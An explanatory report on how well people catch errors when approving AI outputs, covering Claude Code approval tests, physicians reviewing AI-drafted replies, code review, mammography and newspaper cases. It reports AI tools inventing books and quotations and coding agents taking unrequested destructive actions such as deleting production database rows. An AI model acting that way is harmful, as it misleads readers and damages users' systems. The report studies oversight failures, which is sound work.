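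Pairs of people show a similar effect. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who worked alone. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), earlier studies did not find this reduction when the partner was moderately reliable, and a poor partner can make people work harder. A final reviewer may therefore be least attentive when the filter before them is most reliable.

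Even so, the inattentive students and the robot did well together. The robot missed 5 of 96 defects over the whole experiment, and the students working after it missed an average of 1.7 of those 5. Assuming they left its correct marks alone, about 1.8% of all defects got through, compared with about 20% when students worked alone. With full attention, the students working after the robot would have let through about 0.8%, so their inattention roughly doubled a very low miss rate.

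### Laziness and justified trust

Laziness doesn't explain most of these results, although some reviewers surely do know that an item needs a closer look and choose not to take one. The students in the robot experiment searched for just as long as those who worked alone, and the people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment went back to correct their mistakes when they could. Threatening such people with punishment might make them spend longer on each item without helping them notice more.

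A reviewer can also reasonably check a tool less when there is strong evidence that it is reliable and that evidence still applies. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had seen ten correct suggestions in a row. A system that is wrong a quarter of the time would produce such a run about once in 18 attempts, so ten successes were weak grounds for overruling their own reading of a mammogram. The students had better grounds for trusting the robot, which had correctly marked 72 defects. Then its miss rate rose from zero to about 21%, and nobody told them. An AI supplier could put a reviewer in the same position by updating a model.

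Default approval can be the right policy. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes the low-prevalence effect as probably adaptive under most circumstances. In the threshold example, approving everything produces 100 mistakes in 10,000 items, while a suspicious reviewer makes more than 1,000, so approving everything is better if missing a bad item is no worse than stopping a good one.

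Lijo's rough test compares the harm a check prevents with the time it takes. Suppose a check takes three minutes and catches 80% of errors, one item in 1,000 is bad, and a released error wastes 600 minutes. Each check then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 600 minutes, or about half a minute, so the reviewer should let the item through unchecked. Checking becomes worthwhile when a released error does more than 3,750 minutes of harm, or about 62 hours. A clumsy summary of a routine meeting does much less harm than that, but a wrong drug dose could do far more.

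To apply this test, the reviewer needs to know how often that kind of item contains errors. An average over the whole queue isn't enough if the queue mixes meeting summaries with dosage instructions. The reviewer also needs to know how bad the worst errors are and whether anyone could reverse them in time. A mistake in a draft that a colleague will edit tomorrow does less harm than the same mistake in a payment that is sent immediately.

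The reviewer's own catch rate also matters. When a reviewer has too little information, like the Reuters journalist with only a press release, quick approval at least saves the three minutes. But their approval doesn't make the item any safer, so if the possible loss is large, the item should go to someone who can check it.

Approving by default also works only if bad items show some sign that they need a closer look, as an unusually large payment does. An invented quotation often shows none. If the errors that matter have no visible sign, even an alert reviewer will approve nearly all of them.

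A reviewer who approves by default finds few errors, which can look like proof that there are few to find. By Lijo's method, showing that the error share is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 fully checked items without an error, and the count should start again whenever the model or the kind of work changes. One reviewer can rarely do that alone, but an organisation can pool full checks of randomly chosen items from many reviewers. It can also seed the queue with known errors to measure how many a reviewer still catches, but only the random checks can estimate how many real errors there are.

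## Measured results when people approve AI outputs

Anthropic has tested whether people notice a known error placed among the AI actions they approve. The test used Claude Code, its coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. With manual approval switched on, Claude Code shows a prompt before each action and waits for an answer, so the user is the final reviewer of every command.

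### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

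Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points either way.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. The article doesn't say whether the researchers randomised the position of the dangerous prompt. If they didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The later commands probably weren't harder to recognise, because the automated check blocked about the same share throughout.

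Even near the start, about five in six testers approved the command, so a long run of prompts can't be the main reason. Some testers may not have read it, some may not have understood it, and some may not have minded because the code wasn't theirs. The researchers could have separated these explanations by asking some testers directly whether the same commands were dangerous, but Anthropic reports no such comparison. Developers with their own files at risk might well do better than 13.6%, but these testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

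The article also leaves out how many harmless commands the testers blocked. They probably weren't blocking one prompt in seven at random, which would give the same catch rate, because ordinary users of Claude Code reject only 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at about that rate, they were four or five times as likely to block the dangerous one, so some of them could tell the two apart. But after 50 prompts, their catch rate was 5%, barely above the 3% that ordinary users reject.

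The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers blocked only six of them, or about 5%. By comparison, they blocked 15% of the commands it caught. Having these testers review what the check allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands the check missed were evidently harder for people to catch too.

Anthropic published these results in an article announcing that the automated check would replace manual approval as the default for most individual and team subscribers. The company had an interest in the outcome, and the article gives no examples of the dangerous commands. The automated check may have been especially good at blocking the kind of commands used. That would exaggerate the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but it wouldn't explain why so few people blocked a command that was supposed to be clearly dangerous. The article still advises users to review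 high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Prompts and plans in real use

Outside the test, users approve 97% of the prompts for single actions. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the figure for plans is more informative. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands, so they are quite willing to refuse it. But the difference between the two rates can't be read as a difference in attention or in errors caught. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas a command is one technical step whose purpose may be unclear. Plans may also deserve rejection more often. And many rejections probably mean "do it another way", which is a choice between acceptable options.

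Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed. The 97% figure covers only the prompts people left on, so it would be higher if it included the actions they had approved in advance.

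Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

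These users were doing their own work, which partly addresses the objection that the paid testers had nothing to lose. Manual approval failed to stop some serious harm. The comparison between the two modes is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

### Doctors and drafted replies

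Doctors checking AI-drafted messages did somewhat better than the coding testers, but they still missed most of the errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physician edited out each error before "sending" the reply.

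According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with errors in AI-drafted patient messages, while five to seven (25% to 35%) caught them. The errors were either factual inaccuracies or omissions that could harm the patient. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

Seven to nine physicians sent a typical erroneous draft unedited, and roughly four to eight more edited it but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted these edited replies as properly checked.

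Rarity is a poor explanation for the missed errors, because four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained errors. The physicians may have missed them because the drafts read well. Three-quarters of the physicians said the drafts were safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. The study was small, though, with 20 physicians and four errors, and a different four errors could have given a noticeably different catch rate. The physicians also had no real patient waiting for the answer.

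In real clinics, staff seem less inclined to send AI drafts as written. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them first. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City used AI drafts 19.4% of the time.

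Unused drafts can't be counted as errors caught, because the New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The review also reports that drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so a clinician may skip a draft because writing two lines is quicker. The pilots suggest that the simulation exaggerates how often an unedited draft reaches a patient, but they don't show how many errors remain in the drafts that clinicians choose to use.

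### Twice the code and a flat share of reverts

A study of one software company looks more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each developer merged into the company's software every month.

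Active developers proposed an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time about 90% of changes were labeled as AI-authored. Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of the total. One might expect that share to have grown if reviewers had been letting many more errors through.

In the meantime, the number of changes had tripled while the number of human reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

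| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who had reached a limit on how many problems they could catch would behave much like this, although commenting on a change doesn't necessarily mean catching a problem in it.

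Several explanations could account for the revert share staying flat with less human review. Human reviewers may never have stopped many of the errors that lead to reverts. The automated reviewers may have caught those errors instead, or the AI may have written better code. Reverts may also be a bad measure of missed errors, and He and colleagues are cautious about them.

Developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and people who read less of the code will notice fewer faults. A security hole or badly structured code can stay in place for years. Developers can also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. They had no issue-tracker data, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with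 old faults or new ones.

Developers who merged an AI-labelled change were 5.3 percentage points more likely than those who merged other changes to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase within a week. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier generally. The researchers call this result suggestive because they couldn't match a fix to the particular files that an earlier change had altered.

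Another weakness of the revert share is that it counts changes that are themselves reverts and doesn't track whether each AI-written change was later undone. AI-labelled changes were less likely to be reverts, but this may mean only that developers rarely used AI to undo things. The number of reverts can also rise while their share falls, if the total number of changes grows. The researchers estimate that each developer was making 1.4 times as many reverts at April 2026 levels of AI use.

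He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but that they can't rule out slower damage, which seems about right. For a final reviewer, the study is weak evidence that reading less code did no immediate harm, but it doesn't measure the catch rate.

Reviewers elsewhere have also been writing less about each change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Changes written with AI were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely than other changes to get a human review. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes written with AI, and to 46% for other changes.

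At the company that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, an AI-labelled change was about as likely to get a human review as another change of similar size by the same author in the same month. It received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Reviewers were commenting on a smaller share of all changes, not just AI-labelled ones, and by the end nearly all changes were AI work.

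### Mammograms read with AI

The best-designed of these studies also has the best result for people working with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. The researchers waited two years to find out which cancers the radiologists had missed in their ordinary work.

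Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. When AI software was used, it first gave each examination a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two. The software also marked suspicious findings on the image. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

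Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the false alarm rate was the same. The missed cancers are "interval cancers", which doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

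Those figures work out to about 340 cancers found by screening in the AI group and 260 in the other. Screening with AI found nearly 80 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up later. Some of the extra cancers were probably growing too slowly to be noticed within two years, and a few might never have caused trouble. The catch rate did rise by the trial's definition, but mostly because screening with AI found cancers that the other group's two-year count would not have recorded as missed.

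Even on a cautious interpretation, the AI group did at least about as well with 44% less reading. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people working with AI inevitably stop paying attention, especially since cancers were rare, at about 0.7% to 0.8% of examinations.

However, the trial doesn't measure what the last radiologist added, because it compared one whole arrangement with another and no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. The radiologists also looked at each image and decided whether it showed cancer, with the AI's score and marks as help, rather than approving a finished AI output.

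AI support doesn't always raise the share of cancers found in mammography. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* tested radiologists on 758 examinations, half of them with cancer, using two readers and a discussion to settle the result. The radiologists found 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it, but the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. With AI, they missed 23 more cancers and raised 71 fewer false alarms.

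The AI in that experiment was set to behave like radiologists in ordinary screening, where nearly everyone is healthy. It probably moved the readers back towards the threshold they use at work, which was too lenient for a test set with 50% cancers. The Swedish trial is a better guide to real screening, but the experiment is a warning that an AI's threshold can shift the reviewer's, and that a reviewer with fewer false alarms may also be missing more cancers.

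### Approving less and interrupting more

People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

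The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from approving every action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, and it means that a low rejection rate can understate how much people supervise. But part of the rise must occur because users who have switched the prompts off can refuse an action only by interrupting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, perhaps because they were better programmers or had more suitable work.

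Most interruptions also don't clearly show a user catching a mistake. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns, but nobody knows how many turns needed it.

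The timing of review also matters. Stopping an agent halfway through a bad edit is usually good enough because the user can restore the file, but an email to a customer can't be taken back once it's sent. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. Watching may therefore be adequate for most actions, but it can't replace advance approval for the irreversible ones.

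### The five results compared

| Task | Error share | Time per item | Catch rate | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a coding agent's commands, in a test | One command per session (2% if a session has 50 prompts) | – | 13.6% | Harmless commands blocked; whether testers understood the danger |
| Checking AI-drafted replies to patients, in a simulation | 22% | – | 25–35% | Effects on real patients |
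| Reviewing code changes at one company | Unknown | Only waiting times | Unknown; revert share fell slightly | Faults that nobody undid |
| Reading mammograms with AI | 0.7–0.8% | –; total reading work fell 44% | 80.5% (73.8% without AI) | What radiologists add to AI alone |
| Supervising a coding agent in real use | Unknown | Median turn about 45 seconds, which is the agent's time | Unknown; interruptions in 5–9% of turns | Errors missed or stopped too late |

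Only the first two rows measure how often people catch errors in finished AI output. Both catch rates are low and come from artificial settings. The code study and the interruption data don't contradict them, because nobody in those studies counted the errors that got through.

The mammography result is the real exception. Radiologists caught about four cancers in five when fewer than one examination in 100 contained one, while physicians missed most of the errors in a set where more than one draft in five was bad, so the error share doesn't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that finding cancer was the radiologists' whole task. The testers were trying to code and the physicians were trying to answer their messages, so checking was an interruption or an extra. The radiologists also started from the image, whereas the physicians started from an already written reply.

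This is a guess from three studies that differ in almost every other way. Still, someone planning an approval step for AI drafts or commands would do better to start by assuming a catch rate of 15% to 35% than 80%, and then measure their own. It would also help to record how long the reviewer spends on each planted error, because the time suggests why the reviewer missed it. If most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command within a second, they hadn't read it, but if they took ten seconds, they probably hadn't understood it.

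## How AI-written errors got past newspaper editors

In the studies of coding testers and physicians, researchers planted the errors, so they could count the ones those reviewers missed. Newsrooms don't usually plant errors, but when an error is published, journalists and executives often work out who should have caught it.

### A summer reading list

On Sunday 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index". 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* reported that the guide recommended 15 books by real authors, including *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende, who never wrote a book of that name. In an apology that Logan quoted on a writers' forum, Melissa Bell, chief executive of the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said that ten of the 15 were false or invented.

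The freelance writer who produced the list was the first person who could have stopped it. He had used AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, and said he normally checked their output but this time "totally missed it", according to PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert*.

He was working for King Features, a syndicate owned by Hearst that sells comics, columns and ready-made sections to newspapers. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), King Features said it had a strict policy against creating material with AI and that the writer hadn't disclosed his use of it. Such a ban depends on writers admitting that they used AI. The statement doesn't mention anyone checking the facts, and Ragan reports in *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* that the company declined to answer its questions about the policy.

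The *Sun-Times* circulation department bought the section to save money, without involving the newsroom, and trusted King Features to edit it as carefully as the newsroom would have. A spokesman for Chicago Public Media said that nobody there had reviewed the section, and that they had not historically reviewed inserts bought from King Features. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* quotes him as saying, "We falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this."

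Bell had approved the inserts after becoming chief executive in September 2024. Telander quotes her in *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism* as admitting that she "didn’t deeply investigate" them. The only known approval at the newspaper therefore covered the arrangement as a whole and came months before the book list was published.

Readers had no warning either. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) noted that the cover carried the *Sun-Times* name and did not mention a syndicate. On Monday evening a book blogger posted that many of the titles were fake, and by Tuesday morning the story was national news. The *Philadelphia Inquirer*, which had run the same section, removed it from its electronic edition, but neither paper could take back the printed copies.

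The errors were easy to find. Someone who looked up two of the 15 titles at random would have had about a 90% chance of hitting a false one, so lack of time is a poor explanation for why the newspaper missed the errors. Nobody at the newspaper was responsible for checking the list, because everyone assumed that the syndicate had done it, much as Gieber's Wisconsin editors had relied on their news agency for accuracy.

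The paper has since changed its policy on licensed content. A spokesman told Ragan that such content must now state clearly where it comes from and must not look like the newsroom's own work. A new standards team, which includes editors from the newsrooms, also reviews it. The first two changes are mainly for readers. Only the review adds a check, and it will catch errors only if the team looks up the facts.

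### Articles that editors had checked

CNET, a technology news site, published 77 AI-written articles explaining personal finance. Its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said in January 2023 that an editor with expertise in the topic would review, fact-check and edit each one before publication, according to the trade magazine B&T.

After the website Futurism found serious errors in one of CNET's AI-written articles, CNET audited all of them and corrected 41, or 53%. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reported that, according to CNET's Guglielmo, a "small number" needed substantial correction. The other corrected articles had smaller faults, such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague wording. CNET also edited some of the articles for plagiarism.

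One of the worst errors was in a CNET article on compound interest, which implied that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300. An editor could have caught this without a source by noticing that the account would have doubled the customer's money. According to The Desk, CNET's correction ran to more than 160 words and also changed "APR" to "APY", a different kind of interest rate.

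CNET's audit is unusually informative because it covered every article, including those nobody had complained about. It also gives a rough upper limit on how well the editors did, assuming they rejected no drafts outright and added no errors of their own. If all 77 drafts originally contained errors, the editors fully corrected at most 36, or 47%. If fewer drafts were faulty, they corrected a smaller share of the faulty ones.

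The editors may still have caught most of the errors. An editor who fixed nine mistakes in a draft and missed the tenth would count as a failure in this calculation. The audit also included vague wording, which an editor might reasonably have let through. Even so, CNET's own staff found faults in more than half of the articles when they went back to look, so an ordinary editor could have caught many of these errors.

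Heavy editing doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the facts. *I wrote The Future of Truth* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes a book that went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum later found 26 faulty quotations in it, including some that AI had invented. The physicians who edited an AI-drafted reply but left the error in it made the same mistake on a smaller scale.

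### Reporters reviewing their own story

The *Sacramento Bee* seems to have had a much better arrangement in 2026, because the people reviewing the AI's text had reported the story themselves. Its owner, McClatchy, uses a "Content Scaling Agent", built on Anthropic's Claude, to turn reporters' stories into versions for different audiences. McClatchy requires humans to review the tool's output before publication, according to an internal company page reported in TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*.

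In April, the *Bee* used the tool for an article about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. Setty (2026) reported in *Erroneous AI* that one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The reporters behind the original story had reviewed the new version, as McClatchy's policy required, and missed the mistake. The paper later removed the line without publishing a correction.

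McClatchy disputes that this was an error. An executive said the journalists had confirmed that the article was factual, and that an editor later thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made one statement. Whether or not it was an error, people who knew the material well had approved a sentence that a colleague soon decided to change.

The reviewers had their own reporting to compare with the AI's versions, so they can't have lacked information, but they may have lacked time. Setty points out that checking the AI's versions is a new layer of work for reporters, and the vice chair of the paper's union told CapRadio (2026) that the tool's purpose is to increase the volume of content. McClatchy's negotiator said the tool frees journalists to do more original reporting.

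The error may have got through for at least two other reasons. McClatchy had told its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", and anyone who believed that had little reason to compare the versions line by line. The error may also have been hard to notice because its parts were real, so a reporter skimming for anything unfamiliar would have recognised every detail. Setty gives no figure for how long the reporters spent on the article, so it's hard to choose between these explanations.

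### Errors that become public

These cases can show which check failed and sometimes why. They can't show what share of AI errors editors catch, because the errors editors stop rarely become public. A newspaper with five known AI errors may have stopped five others or 5,000.

The *Mississippi Free Press* is an exception because its opinion editor told readers what he had stopped. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases, reports that the editor published an AI-written column by someone using a false identity and became suspicious only when the writer sent an invoice in another name. He then pulled three more columns that showed similar signs. Outsiders would not have known about those three if he had kept quiet. Even so, nobody can say how many other fake columns he missed.

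The errors that become public are also a biased sample. Readers can look up a book, and people notice when a newspaper invents a quotation from them. The *New York Times* took more than two weeks to correct a quotation attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was actually an AI tool's summary of his views. If the tool had instead left out something important he had said, perhaps nobody would have complained. Tobitt's list contains many false quotations and fake authors, perhaps partly because these are easier to expose.

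The list is better evidence of how editors come to rely on each other's checks. The Canadian magazine *Policy Options* accepted an article from an apparently fake writer because other Canadian publications had already run his work. Its editor-in-chief called this a "trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential". Each acceptance made the next editor less suspicious, although none of the editors had established who he was.

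### Sources the reviewer never sees

A reviewer cannot see some errors in the finished text. At the Danish newspaper *Berlingske*, a journalist asked an AI tool to summarise expert quotes from an earlier article. The tool never received the article and made up the material, according to Tobitt. A colleague reading the result would have seen ordinary expert quotes, and would have had to ask what had gone into the tool to find the problem.

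An incomplete search is even harder to detect, because everything in the resulting article may be true. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia. One had asked an AI tool to research a topic she had covered before, and it returned only her own earlier stories. She could recognise the gap only because she had written them.

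Yu and colleagues also asked three AI systems a question whose answer was in a publicly available German investigation. Two failed to find the relevant figures, and the third gave wrong ones. When the researchers supplied the investigation's web address, all three answered correctly. The systems could evidently read the investigation but hadn't found it, and checking the sources they did find wouldn't have revealed the omission. This was one of a few illustrative cases, and the researchers didn't compare the systems with an ordinary web search, so it doesn't show how often such omissions occur or whether AI makes them more common.

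Software can help an editor by recording what it rejects. In *Robo-Reporters*, Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026) gave 50 journalism tasks to four AI agents that used the same language model but organised the work differently. One agent rejected 71.7% of its sources before writing. Mr. Gates rejected even more, much of it duplication, so a high rejection rate isn't necessarily bad. An editor could inspect this agent's rejections, but the software behind some of the other designs hid theirs.

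Interviewees in Yu and colleagues' study mostly treated these gaps as faults in the tool, which they could fix by writing better prompts or doing the research themselves. Those fixes work only for gaps they know about. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) argue in *FAccT-Checked*, a review of research on AI in journalism, that editorial judgment passes to language models through everyday habits like these, without anyone deciding that it should.

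### One approval, many versions

AI also makes it easy to produce many versions of a story, so an editor may approve the original without seeing the versions some readers get. Yu and colleagues had language models adapt 12 news articles for five kinds of audience. For each article, a researcher had listed two to four pieces of information, including qualifications and context, that readers needed to understand it, and a journalist had checked the list.

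The adapted versions always kept the main idea but only about 75% of the essential information. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised this by only about five percentage points. The versions also left out different information for different readers. When Gemini wrote versions for people with intermediate language skills and for specialists, on average about a third of the essential points that appeared in either version were missing from the other.

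The exact figures depend on what the researchers considered essential, and they come from only twelve articles. Another AI model did most of the scoring, although it largely agreed with people on a sample of 103 judgments. But the basic problem doesn't depend on the percentages. If a story says that a drug worked in a small early trial, a version that says only that the drug worked omits an important qualification, and an editor who approved the original has no way of knowing it was dropped.

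Reviewing every version of an article takes time. One interviewee described making ten short versions and checking each for factual accuracy, which turns one review into eleven. Another doubted that journalists could read everything if there were "a thousand versions or a thousand users". A check for false statements can also miss omissions, so the reviewer would do better to compare each version with a short list of points it must contain.

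### The European exemption for reviewed text

EU law gives publishers a reason to have a person review AI-written text. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, passed in 2024, requires publishers to disclose when AI has generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has had human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This rule, which the Act's original timetable applied from August 2026, is separate from the Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems.

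A publisher must meet both conditions, so it isn't enough for an editor to accept responsibility for text that nobody has reviewed or controlled. But Article 50(4) doesn't specify how long a review must take or whether the reviewer must consult any sources. CNET is American and published its articles before the Act, but they would probably have qualified for the exemption, even though more than half needed correcting. The *Bee*'s article probably would have too. The case for exempting the "Heat Index" would have been weaker, although a summer reading list may not be a matter of public interest in the first place.

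There is a reasonable case for the exemption. If an editor has checked an AI draft thoroughly and takes responsibility for it like any other article, readers learn little about its accuracy from a label and may be put off by it. But outsiders exposed the errors at both the *Sun-Times* and CNET, and a label would help outsiders decide what to check. The exemption lets publishers omit that label after a review that may have caught very little.

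Yu and colleagues argue that meaningful editorial control requires both approving the original and ensuring that the versions keep its essential information. Article 50(4) doesn't mention versions, so a publisher might interpret editorial control more narrowly.

A journalist's name on an article does not prove that they reviewed it. In September 2026, Cleveland.com, the *Plain Dealer*'s website, published a story under the name of a reporter who was on her honeymoon and said she "did not write or review a word of it". The site said it had added her name by mistake, and it changed the byline to credit a desk that uses AI tools.

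## Arranging the work so that checking can happen

Several of the newspapers' mistakes had more to do with how the papers arranged the work than with the people doing it. Nobody at the *Sun-Times* had the job of checking the reading list, and reporters at the *Bee* had to review AI versions on top of their usual work. An organisation can change these conditions, but every remedy has a drawback, usually the extra time it takes, and there is little evidence for some popular remedies.

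### Limiting the queue

A queue limit caps the work at what a reviewer can check properly, for example 120 items in six hours at three minutes each. The organisation holds back any further items or doesn't generate them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and slowing or pausing the AI agents when the work exceeds it.

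Some items take longer to review than others, so Naito proposes limiting the queue's total load, estimated from features a computer can count, such as claims, pages and cited sources. That way, nobody has to read an item to decide whether it can join the queue. Naito hasn't tested how well such a count predicts review time.

The best evidence for a minimum time comes from the patent examiners, who approved more applications when promotions cut their time per application. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) found a similar effect in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, where people in simulated airport screening performed worse with five seconds per bag than with ten.

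People may also hurry because they can see others waiting. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) compared the same 1,482 screeners working beside passengers and in a quiet remote room. Across 642,035 test images, they missed 13% of threats beside the passengers and 8.7% fewer in the quiet room, a modest gain of about one percentage point. Noise and perhaps lighting also differed, so the waiting passengers may not be the cause. Still, hiding the number of waiting items from someone reviewing AI outputs would be easy to try.

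The main drawback of a queue limit is delay. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of this problem, counts the delay that each extra minute of review adds for all the items waiting behind it. Waits grow steeply as the reviewer gets busier. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and reviews averaging three minutes, an item waits 12 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 57 minutes at 95%. A sensible limit therefore leaves the reviewer some idle time.

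Locking the approve button for a minute is a weaker version of the same idea. Reviewers can wait out the minute without checking, and the students who checked circuit boards after a robot spent as long on them as the students working alone but missed more defects.

### Routing by risk

In most queues, reviewers spend nearly all their time on good items. Routing sends them the items most likely to be wrong, or most harmful if they are, and releases the others without individual review. The routing rule can be as simple as "every payment above $10,000", or it can use a score from the AI system.

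If routing sends a share *r* of the errors to a reviewer who catches a share *d* of those, the pipeline catches *r* × *d* of all errors, which can't exceed *r* even if the reviewer is perfect.

A score can be a poor guide to which items need review. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight setups of one AI model sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into policy topics. The setups were about equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%. But a rule that flagged every answer scoring below 0.99 would have sent a reviewer 0.9% of the answers from one setup and 41.0% from another, partly because some of the scores came from a point in the output before the final answer. An organisation can't choose a sensible threshold without testing it on items whose correct answers it knows.

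Releasing whatever several AI systems agree on isn't safe either. All eight setups agreed on about 900 questions, but their answer differed from the human coders' label on 191 of them. The coders were probably wrong about some of these, but a rule based on agreement would have released all 191 answers unread.

Better scores can save reviewers a good deal of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the second system's scores were better at indicating which of its answers were doubtful.

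Reviewers also need to check a random sample of unflagged items to find the errors that routing misses. The food-assistance simulation described earlier, from *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, shows the value of this. However, flagged cases in that simulation did not go on to ordinary review, so if the person handling a flag failed to correct the error, nobody looked again. The combined system was more vulnerable to these failures than to errors the AI had not flagged.

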